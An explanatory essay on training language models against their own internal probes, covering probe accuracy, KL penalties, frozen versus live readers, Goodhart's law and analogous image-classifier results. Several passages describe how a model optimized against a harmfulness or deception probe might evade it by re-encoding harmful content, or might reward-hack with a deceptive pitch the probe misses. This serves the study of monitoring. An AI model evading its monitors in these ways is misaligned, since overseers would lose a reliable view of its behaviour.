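# What happens when a model's internal representation of a value is used as an optimization target

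## Probes, concept directions and what it means to optimize one

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to compute the next word. A simple formula applied to the activations can often distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or true statements from false ones. Researchers first used such formulas to study and monitor models. More recently, they have begun to use the formulas' output in training. For example, a formula scores harmfulness, and training changes the model until the score is low.

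Developers usually train a chat model on its visible answers. Libon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* that a capable model may learn to give answers that look right without acquiring the behaviour its developers wanted, and that a signal from inside the model might be harder to satisfy in this way. Internal signals are also appealing because they are cheap. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used them in *Features as Rewards* to train a model to make up fewer facts, and each graded answer cost about a ninetieth of what it cost with their reference grader, a large model with web search. The worry is that the internal score tracked harmfulness in a model nobody had trained to lower that score, and it may stop tracking harmfulness once someone does.

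### Reading a concept from activations

A chat model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector for each one, often of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and most probes read its value at one layer and one token.

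Suppose a user asks a chat model for instructions for making a bomb, and the model begins to comply. Write h for the activation at some token of the answer. A linear probe for harmfulness computes

z = w · h + b

where w holds one weight for each coordinate of h, and b is a constant. A positive z counts as harmful. If h had only three coordinates, (0.5, 2, −1), with w = (2, 1, 0) and b = −1, the probe score z would be 1 + 2 + 0 − 1 = 2, and the probe would flag the token. Real probes differ mainly in the number of coordinates. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method as a diagnostic tool, and found that a linear formula separated the classes better the deeper in the network they looked.

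The weights come from labelled examples. Libon and colleagues fitted their harmfulness probes on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from a public dataset, BeaverTails. They gave every token the label of its whole answer, so even a harmless opening like "Sure, here is" counts as harmful if the rest of the answer is. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes a deception probe trained on prompts that told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person. The training procedure fitted a logistic regression (which converts z into a probability) after each layer, kept the layer that best separated honest from deceptive test examples, and used the raw z as the score. Both probes learn to predict the label, which only approximates the target property, meaning the property people want the score to measure. For example, a model's activations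 when it lies on instruction may differ from its activations when it lies without being told to.

The weights w also define a direction in the space of activations, and a concept direction is any such direction along which researchers read or change a concept. The difference of means is an even simpler way to find one. Researchers average the activations over harmful answers, subtract the average over harmless ones, and scale the result v to length one. The score is then v · h. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used this method to detect whether a model is processing a test or a real deployment. It computed a direction for each of 80 layers on each of six datasets, 480 in total, and compared them with random directions and with crude cues such as prompt length.

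*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) explains that a fitted probe's direction may differ from the difference of means because another direction detects the concept more accurately. The difference of means estimates how activations shift when the concept is present, provided the examples do not also differ in other ways. A direction that detects a concept well can therefore be a poor one to move activations along.

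A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained without labels to rebuild each activation from a few entries of a large dictionary. Each entry, or feature, has its own direction and a value for how strongly the current input uses it. Fel and colleagues trained one on a model for chest X-rays, with 12,288 features, of which 64 could be active at once. A language model then examined what activated the features and described one as the course of a chest drain. Because such names are assigned after training, somebody still has to check that they fit.

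### How accurate is a probe?

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a harmfulness probe, this is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful answer scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe scores 1, random guessing scores 0.5, and a probe below 0.5 tends to score the harmless answer higher. Fel and colleagues measured 0.87 for a harmfulness probe on Mistral 7B, a small chat model, before they trained the model further.

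AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks examples. Acting on its scores requires a threshold, and a probe that ranks well can still miss many of the cases it is meant to detect. Prasad and colleagues trained a probe to detect invented claims, and it had an AUROC of 0.94 on its validation examples. They then ran it on the trained model with a threshold of 0.7, using another probe to select the passages to check. At least 85% of the flags were correct, but the two probes together missed about four in ten of the invented claims.

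An AUROC also depends on the examples used to measure it. A score of 0.87 on BeaverTails does not guarantee similar performance on kinds of answers that BeaverTails does not contain, and training may lead a model to write those kinds of answers.

### Rewards, policy gradients and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, a model answers a prompt, something scores the answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward, and the model being trained is called the policy. Policy-gradient methods sample several answers, then raise the probability of the tokens in those that scored well and lower it for those that scored badly. If the reward is minus the harmfulness score z, and the chat model answers the bomb request once with instructions (z = 2) and once with a refusal (z = −1), the rewards are −2 and 1, and the update shifts probability towards the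 refusal. The scorer only has to supply a number for each answer, so it can be a person, a program, another model or a probe.

Nothing in this procedure keeps the answers sensible if some odd text happens to score well. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two distributions p and q over the next token,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

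which is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. Training then maximizes the reward minus β times the divergence between the model and a reference model, normally the one it started from. A large β keeps the model close to its old way of writing, and a small one lets it move.

The KL penalty compares output probabilities. Two models can give nearly the same probabilities and still have different activations, so the penalty does not by itself prevent changes in the activations the probe reads. It also applies only to the text it is computed on. Libon and colleagues computed theirs on a fixed pool of benign exchanges, which protected the model's ordinary usefulness without directly restraining its answers to harmful requests, the behavior they wanted to change.

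### Four uses of a probe score

When the harmfulness probe is used as a monitor, it runs alongside the chat model, and nobody trains the model on the probe's output. A high score on the bomb answer might block the reply or send it to a human reviewer. The score can still be wrong, but the chat model is under no training pressure to make it wrong.

A probe's score can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, as just described. Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to retract or correct its own doubtful claims, using one probe to score the retractions and another to score the corrections. Training on these scores changes which answers the model tends to write.

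A probe score can also serve directly as a loss. Because z is a simple formula in h, and h depends smoothly on the model's weights, the training software can pass gradients through the activations to calculate how to change each weight so that z falls for the same answer. Libon and colleagues penalized max(0, 1 + z) at each token of the model's answers, so the penalty on a token stopped once its score reached −1. This loss pushes h straight against w, because the score falls fastest in that direction. It has no separate term that rewards different text, so any change in what the model writes has to come from the changed weights. Wehner and Fritz (2025) also used probe predictions as training penalties in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*.

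Finally, researchers can act on the concept direction itself. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes, h′ = h + αv, where a negative α moves the model away from the concept. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the effect ends when the addition stops. Researchers can also edit the model permanently. One common kind of edit alters the weights so that the layers' outputs have no component along v, which has roughly the effect of replacing h with h − (v · h)v. Libon and colleagues started one of their experiments from a version of the Llama 3 8B chat model that had lost its refusal direction through such an edit and so complied with harmful requests. Steering and one-shot edits don't involve a long search for a high score, but someone still chooses the direction, the layer and the strength, often by trying several and keeping the best.

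One direction can serve in more than one of these roles. Wehner and Fritz cite earlier work that used the same steering vectors both to monitor character traits and to control them.

### Goodhart's law, and a model that computes its own measurement

The general worry about training on a measurement is known as Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 conference paper that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia first published the paper, which was reprinted in 1984 as *Problems of Monetary Management*. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

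Goodhart was thinking of a fairly stable relation between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates, which he and a colleague had found in British data around 1970. The Bank of England used the finding as one argument for dropping direct limits on lending in 1971, since a stable relation meant that it could control the quantity of money through interest rates alone. Within about two years, bank lending and the money stock had grown far faster than the relation predicted. Goodhart later attributed much of this growth to the reform itself, which had led banks to compete for deposits by offering higher rates. Some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed, which increased the measured money stock but had little effect on the rest of the economy.

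Wehner and Fritz ask whether a model trained against a probe learns to evade detection instead of giving up the behaviour. Most kinds of Goodhart failure can affect any imperfect score. A teacher who marks essays by word count, for example, will get padded essays, but the students cannot change how she counts. Training on activations adds a less usual problem, because the model being optimized may also compute the measurement. Fel and colleagues describe a model trained on its own representations as "optimized against the very instrument used to observe it". In z = w · h + b, the activation h depends on both the text and the model's weights. The harmfulness score of the bomb answer can therefore fall because the model now writes something else, or because it writes the same instructions and encodes them differently.

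### What "frozen" means

Whether the second route is open depends on two choices, and papers use the word "frozen" for both.

Researchers can keep the probe's w and b fixed while the chat model trains, or refit the probe on the changed model's activations. Libon and colleagues refitted theirs after every update, usually continuing from the probe's current weights and in one variant starting from scratch. They used the same 1,500 labelled answers each time. Refitting this way can adjust the probe to changes in how the model encodes those answers, but it adds no examples of what the model has since learned to write.

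The other choice is which model's activations the probe receives. A live reader takes them from the model in training. A frozen reader takes them from a copy that never changes. The model in training writes an answer, the copy processes the text, and the probe scores the copy's activations. Libon and colleagues use "frozen probes" to mean fixed probes on a live reader, while Prasad and colleagues use "frozen parameters" to mean those of the reader.

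| Probe | Reader | Can the score of an unchanged text move during training? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Live | Yes, if the model encodes the text differently | "Frozen" probes of Libon and colleagues |
| Refitted | Live | Yes, through the model and through the new probe weights | "Continuously updated" probes of Libon and colleagues |
| Fixed | Frozen | No | Reward probes of Prasad and colleagues |

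Refitting a probe on a frozen reader changes little without new labelled examples, because the reader's activations on the old ones stay the same.

With a fixed probe and a frozen reader, the score depends only on the text, as it does with an ordinary reward model that scores outputs. The model in training can still find text that the probe scores wrongly, but it cannot change how the text is scored. The frozen reader can be a different model from the one in training. In one experiment, Fel and colleagues had a 35-billion-parameter model read what a 9-billion-parameter model wrote. They also warn that blocking the gradient through a score does not freeze the reader. If the score comes from the live model, that model's activations still shift with every update, whatever caused the update.

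Researchers also refit probes after training to find out whether the concept is still readable. For the harmfulness probe, this means three checks: grading the new answers without the probe, running the original probe on the trained model, and fitting a new probe. The results can differ. The model may have become less harmful while the original probe stopped working. Or it may be as harmful as before but score low on the original probe, while a new probe still separates harmful answers from harmless ones.

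## How a probe score comes apart from the property it stands for

A harmfulness probe measures harm at second hand. At best, the activations it reads carry what the model itself represents as harmful. Write V for the target property, C for the model's own concept of it and X for the probe score, all on one scale where high is good (for a harmfulness probe, X is −z). Then

X − V = (X − C) + (C − V)

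The reading error, X − C, measures how inaccurately the probe reads the model's concept. The concept error, C − V, is the difference between that concept and the property people care about.

Suppose a user asks a small chat model for a stronger bathroom cleaner, and the model suggests mixing bleach with vinegar, which gives off chlorine gas. If the model doesn't associate the mixture with danger, its activations look like those for any other cleaning tip. Even a probe with no reading error would give the answer a good score, because the activations lack the relevant fact. Training on the score only discourages answers that the model represents as harmful, so it would favour the bleach tip over one that the model represents as slightly risky.

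Reading errors are easier to repair. For example, a model may represent bomb instructions as harmful even when it writes them as a poem, but a probe trained on ordinary prose may miss them. Adding poems to the probe's labelled training examples could fix that.

How much the concept error matters depends on the developers' goal. A model that has learned a popular myth and repeats it meets the goal of honesty, meaning that its output matches what it represents as true, but not the goal of giving true answers. The split assumes that the model has a single concept C for the probe to read. The model might instead have overlapping concepts of violence, illegality and rudeness, and a harmfulness probe would then read some mixture of them.

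Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, encountered a similar division in reward models that score text rather than activations. They used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate its labels, so that they could measure how far the smaller models' scores diverged from the large model's under optimization. The main limitation they named is that this setup leaves out any difference between the labels and what people actually want. One of their examples of such a difference was a robot hand, trained on human ratings, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

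### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classifies these failures by what makes the proxy diverge from the goal. In its basic setting, someone who cannot observe the goal accepts only states whose proxy value exceeds a threshold.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so when the proxy value is high, noise has usually helped raise it. If a developer samples 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the best probe score, that answer is probably better than average, but the probe probably also overrates it. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure.

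Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection leads outside the region where anyone has observed how the proxy relates to the goal. Sometimes the formula relating the two was too simple and fitted only the ordinary range, as a straight line fits a short piece of a curve. In other cases the relation itself changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low above its design limit. If a probe's labelled answers all scored between −4 and 4 and training pushes the score to 15, nobody has checked what answers at 15 are like. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

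Causal Goodhart comes from intervening on a system instead of selecting among its states. For example, a teacher who alters grades improves the results without helping students learn. Steering can do the same to a probe. Adding αv to the activations h, where v is a unit vector, raises the score v · h by exactly α, whatever the model then writes. The text improves only if later layers use that direction in the right way, and showing that they do requires causal evidence. Training can also intervene on the wrong variable. In an example from Gao and colleagues, long answers tend to be good because informative answers tend to be longer, and a model rewarded for length learns to write longer answers that are no better.

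Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with different aims. This may be a user who knows that a probe screens requests and words a request to get past it. It may also be the model in training. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a "cobra effect", named after a story about colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. They represent it as an agent whose new goal is its old goal plus someone else's metric. A training objective that adds a probe score to a task reward has the same form. If the task reward is based on sales and the probe penalizes deception, the model may score highest with a sales pitch that deceives customers in a way the probe misses. Whether a language model has aims in the required sense is open to dispute. Gao and colleagues judged their GPT-3-generation models too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that their findings might not apply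 to models capable of them.

### The normal case

The regressional form has a simple model. Let V and the error E be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and let X = V + E. Once X is known, nothing distinguishes V from E, so they have the same expected value. Since they add up to X, each must account for half of it:

E[V | X] = X/2

Here E[·] means an average, and E alone means the error. For other variances, Gao and colleagues give the property's share of the score as Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)).

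If a probe's score X is the sum of the true value V and an independent error, each with a standard normal distribution, then X has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the highest score among 1,000 answers averages about 4.6. On average, V contributes 2.3 of that and error contributes the rest. Choosing the answer with the highest V would have given an average V of 3.24.

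In this model, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set still raises V. The top scorer among a million answers has a score of about 6.9 and a V of about 3.4. But the score is worse at ranking the top answers. X and V correlate at 0.71 across all answers, but at only about 0.24 among those that score above 4.6. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that, for normal variables, if V varies more than the error, this correlation falls to zero as the threshold rises while V keeps growing, an outcome they call benign.

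They also allow V and E to be correlated. With variances a and b and covariance c, the average V above a high threshold m is roughly

m (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The numerator a + c is the covariance of V with the score. So if the variables are jointly normal and the score correlates positively with the property, selecting harder on the score never lowers the property on average. Gao and colleagues saw the true score rise and then fall as they optimized the proxy, and concluded that regressional Goodhart with well-behaved noise could not fully explain this.

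A developer who knows the variances can halve every score to get an unbiased estimate of V, which is why *Embedded Agency* rates this as the easiest form to beat. Halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so the correction affects the choice of answer only when some scores are noisier than others. If V has variance 1, a score of 4 with an error variance of 3 gives an estimated V of 1, while a score of 3 with an error variance of 0.5 gives an estimated V of 2.

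### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has a heavy tail if its large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with such errors, extreme selection can achieve nothing at all. In the notation used here, their theorem requires that

- V and E are independent, and V has a finite average;
- E is subexponential, which means that for large x, the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely to exceed x as one error alone;
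- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than E, so that t^p · Pr(V > t) / Pr(E > t) goes to zero for some p > 1.

Then, as the threshold t rises, the average V among answers with X ≥ t returns to its average over all answers.

For example, let V be standard normal as before, and let an error exceed x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1.

| Answers kept | Average V |
|---|---|
| All | 0 |
| X > 3 | 1.3 |
| X > 5 | 0.8 |
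| X > 10 | 0.3 |
| X > 100 | 0.03 |

Moderate selection works well, but the benefit disappears as selection gets stronger. An error above 100 occurs in about one in a million answers, while a V near 100 almost never occurs. Nearly every answer with a score above 100 therefore scores that high because of its error, and since the errors are independent of V, selecting these answers does little to raise V. Yet X and V correlate at 0.76 here, slightly better than in the normal case, so a developer who compared the two probes on ordinary data would choose this one.

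El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which overoptimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. If the measurement error is independent of the true value V, selecting for high scores cannot lower the average V, because a higher V always makes a given threshold easier to reach. This guarantee no longer holds if the error depends on V. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which V averages 1 and cannot go below zero, and large errors tend to occur when V is small. Selecting for high scores then drives the average V towards zero. In one version, answers that score above 100 have an average V of about one ten-thousandth. Giving the error a lighter tail makes V fall faster, so lighter tails are not always safer.

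### Does a KL penalty help?

A KL penalty may not help when errors are heavy-tailed. With the errors from the table, raising the share of answers with an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred increases the average score by about 15 and leaves V unchanged, while the KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.15. Raising the share with an error above a million to one in 100,000 increases the score by the same amount, with a divergence of about 0.0003. By comparison, picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any average score, however high, with a divergence as small as one likes.

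The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence both grow without limit, and that V may grow too. They think the bad outcome is more likely when developers cap the divergence or adjust the penalty to hold the divergence at a target.

When V and E are normally distributed, a penalty of strength β gives an average score of 2/β, an average V of 1/β, and a divergence of 1/β². The penalty determines how far the optimization goes, but half of the average score is still error. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if V and E are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper bound, and the score varies continuously, then the average V grows without limit as β shrinks.

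### A rare answer that wins

A higher score can also go with less of the property when there is no heavy tail. Suppose a developer uses an honesty probe's score as the reward for a chat model, hoping for correct answers. The model gives three kinds of answer to one question.

| Answer | Frequency | Correct (V) | Score (X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | 49.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Repeats "I want to be completely honest with you" and never answers | 1% | 0 | 3 |

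By the usual measures the probe is excellent. X and V correlate at 0.85, and the AUROC for telling correct answers from the rest is 0.98. Now sample n answers and keep the one with the highest score. The result is correct if the sample contains at least one correct answer and no repetitive one, which has probability

0.99ⁿ − 0.495ⁿ

This is about 0.50 for a single answer and rises to 0.93 for six. It falls to 0.37 for 100 answers and is practically zero for 1,000. Repetitive answers were too rare to affect the correlation much, but a large enough sample almost always contains one.

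Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gives a similar result. Gans (2026) explains in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that the optimal policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(X/β) and rescales. With β = 1, 66% of the answers are correct, compared with 45% at β = 0.5 and under 2% at β = 0.25. A strong penalty therefore protects against the rare answer but allows only a modest improvement. No value of β matches the 93% from choosing among six samples, because that procedure uses only the order of the scores, while KL-penalized training also depends on how much higher the repetitive answer scores.

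Capping the score at 1 solves the problem in this example. The repetitive answer can then only tie with the correct one. Because the repetitive answer started out much rarer, the share of correct answers approaches 98% as the penalty weakens. The loss that Libon and colleagues used, which stops once the harmfulness score reaches −1, works as the same kind of cap. A cap offers less protection if bad answers can reach it and good ones seldom do.

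A cap also gives more answers the same score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that any simple evaluator gives equal scores to some very different behaviours, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one. For a linear probe, this follows from the formula for the score, w · h + b, which doesn't change when h moves at right angles to w.

### Which assumptions are doubtful for real probes?

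The least plausible assumption is that a probe's error is independent of V, because probes tend to err on particular kinds of text, and those kinds also differ in quality. Without independence, selecting for higher scores can stop raising V even if the error averages zero at every value of V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal and the error is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero elsewhere. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from cases where V is between −1 and 1. They give the limit of V as 0 in a footnote, but their formula implies 1. In either case V stops growing, whereas it would have kept growing if the errors were normal and independent of V.

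Little is known about the tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two output-based reward models, using 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of about 13. If the tails are light, something else must explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are dependent, but they allow that a stronger search might still find heavy tails.

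These results may not transfer to probes. A score over a finite set of possible inputs can't strictly have a heavy tail, but it can behave as if it had one over the range that matters. Converting z to a probability bounds the score, but using raw z as the reward allows extreme values. The 1,500 labelled answers used for Libon and colleagues' harmfulness probe are too few to show how it behaves on an answer that occurs once in a million.

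The guarantee that V will grow without limit is also of little use for harmlessness, because an answer cannot be more than completely harmless. Once an answer reaches that point, any further increase in its score is error.

Finally, all these calculations treat V and E as fixed for each answer, so optimization can only change how often the model gives that answer. This holds for a frozen reader, but with a live reader, training can also change E for an unchanged text, and none of the theorems above limits how much E can change.

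## What maximizing learned concepts produced in image models

Researchers maximized learned concepts in image classifiers long before anyone trained a language model on a probe. They took a trained network, kept its weights fixed, and searched for an image that maximized one of its values. Each image therefore had a fixed score, as a text does when the probe and the model reading it are both frozen. The results are also easy to check, because anyone can look at an image with a high dog score and see whether it contains a dog.

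### Activation maximization

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method and named it activation maximization. Let x be the list of an image's pixel values and h(x) the activation of one unit in the network. The method looks for

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where ρ limits the overall size of the pixel values. The search starts from random pixels. At each step it computes how the activation would change with each pixel, moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and rescales the image to the average size of the training images. It stops when the activation hardly rises any more.

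Erhan and colleagues tried this on small networks trained on handwritten digits and patches of natural images. To their surprise, nine random starting points mostly led to the same pattern for a given unit, even in the third layer.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to whole classes. Their network sorted photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes such as dog breeds and household objects. They maximized

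S(x) − λ‖x‖²

where S is the score for one class and λ sets the penalty on large pixel values. They used the raw score because the class's probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. An image can reach a high "goose" probability just by looking very unlike everything else.

### Images that fool classifiers

Simonyan and colleagues' pictures contained some recognizable parts, such as dog faces and cup handles. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) measured how confident a classifier could be about images that people could not recognize at all. Their main method was an evolutionary search that kept the best image so far for each class, randomly altered one of them, and replaced any class's image if the altered version got a higher confidence for that class.

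One version of the search changed individual pixels, and the other changed formulas that generate patterns with symmetry and repetition. People had already used such formulas to breed recognizable pictures by picking the ones they liked, so the formulas could have produced recognizable objects here too.

| Classifier | What the search changed | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
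| Handwritten digits | Pattern formulas | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | Pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | Pattern formulas | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The digit classifier misclassified fewer than 1% of ordinary test digits, yet it labeled static with near certainty. On ImageNet, the pixel search mostly failed but reached 99% confidence for 45 classes. The pattern search produced images that the network classified with about as much confidence as real photographs. Gradient ascent, the method of Simonyan and colleagues, also produced mostly unrecognizable images with 99.99% confidence.

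Many of the patterns made some sense once people knew the label. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. The images only had to contain features that distinguish a class from the other 999, so those features didn't have to form an object. Some images repeated one element many times, and removing the extra copies often lowered the model's confidence slightly.

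Nguyen and colleagues suspected the cause was that a classifier learns the probability of a label given an image, p(y|x), but not how likely the image itself is, p(x). Training determines where the boundaries between classes lie near real photographs, but the regions between those boundaries extend far into parts of image space that contain no photographs. Manheim and Garrabrant's term for this kind of failure is extremal Goodhart.

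For a linear score w · x, the highest-scoring input of a given length ρ points along w and scores ρ‖w‖. An input in a random direction typically has a score of size ρ‖w‖/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. With 10,000 pixels, the optimized input therefore scores about 100 times as high as a typical random one. The classifier can label a photograph correctly even if the photograph points in a very different direction from w.

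Nguyen and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding the fooling images to the training data as a separate class and training a new network. For digits, the search still found images with 99.99% confidence after fifteen rounds of this. For ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But when shown 70 recognizable pictures that people had bred with the same kind of formulas, the new network put 45 in the fooling class. It had at least partly learned to detect the drawing method, and that would not necessarily protect it from a different search.

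The other remedy was to average the confidence of three networks with different designs, but the search still found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes. Networks trained on the same photographs evidently share some weaknesses, so several probes trained on the same labelled answers might too.

### Why legible pictures needed outside constraints

Feature visualization uses optimized inputs to show what a part of a network responds to. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found that unrestricted gradient ascent produces an image dominated by fine, repetitive noise. They did not fully understand why, but traced part of the noise to layers that skip or pool pixels, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Researchers had to remove such noise to learn what a unit detects, and the paper describes how.

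Regularizers make the optimized images look more natural by restricting them, some more strongly than others. A mild one penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels or blurs the image at each step, which suppresses noise but also real edges. Another shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep a high score. A much stronger one limits the search to images generated by a second network that has learned what photographs look like. This gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the second network.

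A recognizable image is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. If the search can return only dog-like or cat-like images and the "dog" score selects a dog, the score ranks animals correctly, but static might score even higher. Nguyen and colleagues also found that regularization made images more recognizable at slightly lower confidence, so the constraint kept the search from reaching higher scores.

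A clear image can still mislead about what a unit detects. For one unit, Olah and colleagues obtained an image that looked like the top of a dog's head. When they had the search produce several different images, some had no eyes, but all had fur texture. The unit also responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar colour and texture, which supported the idea that it detected fur texture rather than dogs' heads.

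### Errors, or evidence that people don't use?

The noise resembles adversarial examples, which are photographs changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the classifier's label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples often exploit real evidence, although both they and the noise seem to exploit errors in the network.

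Their definitions use two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1, and a feature f that turns an image into a number. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[y · f(x)] > 0. It is robust if the average stays positive when an adversary makes the worst permitted change to each image:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] > 0

where the minimum runs over the permitted changes δ. Suppose cat photographs are brighter by 0.01 at certain pixels and dog photographs darker by 0.01. A network can add up thousands of such pixels and predict the class well. An adversary who may change every pixel by 0.02 can reverse the pattern without touching the ears or the tail, so the feature is useful but not robust.

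Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to test whether networks rely on such features. They altered each training photograph imperceptibly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it a chosen class, then labelled it with that class. A photograph labelled "cat" might plainly show a dog to a person. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

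The second classifier reached 63.3% accuracy on real photographs when the new labels were random, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. This suggests that the alterations did more than exploit quirks of the first classifier, since the second would otherwise have learned nothing useful about real photographs. In a harder version, every class received one fixed wrong label, so a classifier that relied on visible shapes would get the test photographs wrong, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

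Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that the alterations also contain faint traces of ordinary visible features. In the random-label version, he attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy to these traces. The traces leave most of the accuracy unexplained, and visible features cannot easily explain the result with fixed wrong labels.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some alterations fool a network without using useful features. He searched for alterations that fooled one network while ten others, trained on the same data, still gave the right label. These fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard alterations. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with them, accuracy on real photographs was 2.5%. Ilyas and colleagues accepted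 this in their reply, and said they had claimed only that useful non-robust features exist and cause part of the problem. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also separates alterations that use such features from "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular set of weights.

There is less agreement about how strange the useful features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are generally useful, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

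The two explanations imply different fixes for anyone optimizing a probe. Requiring several independently trained probes to agree may remove a blind spot specific to one set of weights. It won't remove a feature that really predicts the label, because all the probes will learn it, and more training data of the same kind will reinforce it. For example, if harmful answers in the data tend to use numbered steps, relying on numbered steps helps a probe predict the label.

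### Classifiers trained to resist small changes

Adversarial training discourages reliance on brittle features. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss L(x, y). Adversarial training minimizes

E[max L(x + δ, y)], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

so that at each step the procedure first finds the most damaging small change to each photograph and then trains the network on the altered version.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They adjusted one photograph until its activations in the second-to-last layer nearly matched those of a second photograph. The result still looked like the first photograph when they used an ordinary network, but like the second when they used an adversarially trained one. In the adversarially trained network, maximizing a single unit also produced recognizable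 features without any regularizer, whether the search began from a photograph or from noise. The effect extended well beyond the small image changes permitted in training.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used a robust classifier to generate pictures by raising a class score. The results looked fairly realistic, partly because the search started from blurry images with the typical statistics of the class and could move only a limited distance from them.

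Santurkar and colleagues' evaluation was itself a small case of Goodhart's law. The Inception Score rates generated images partly by how confidently another classifier labels them. On ImageNet, their method scored 259.0, above the 233.1 of BigGAN, then a leading image generator. It did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better). They explained that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which carry over to other classifiers and so get the confident labels that raise the Inception Score.

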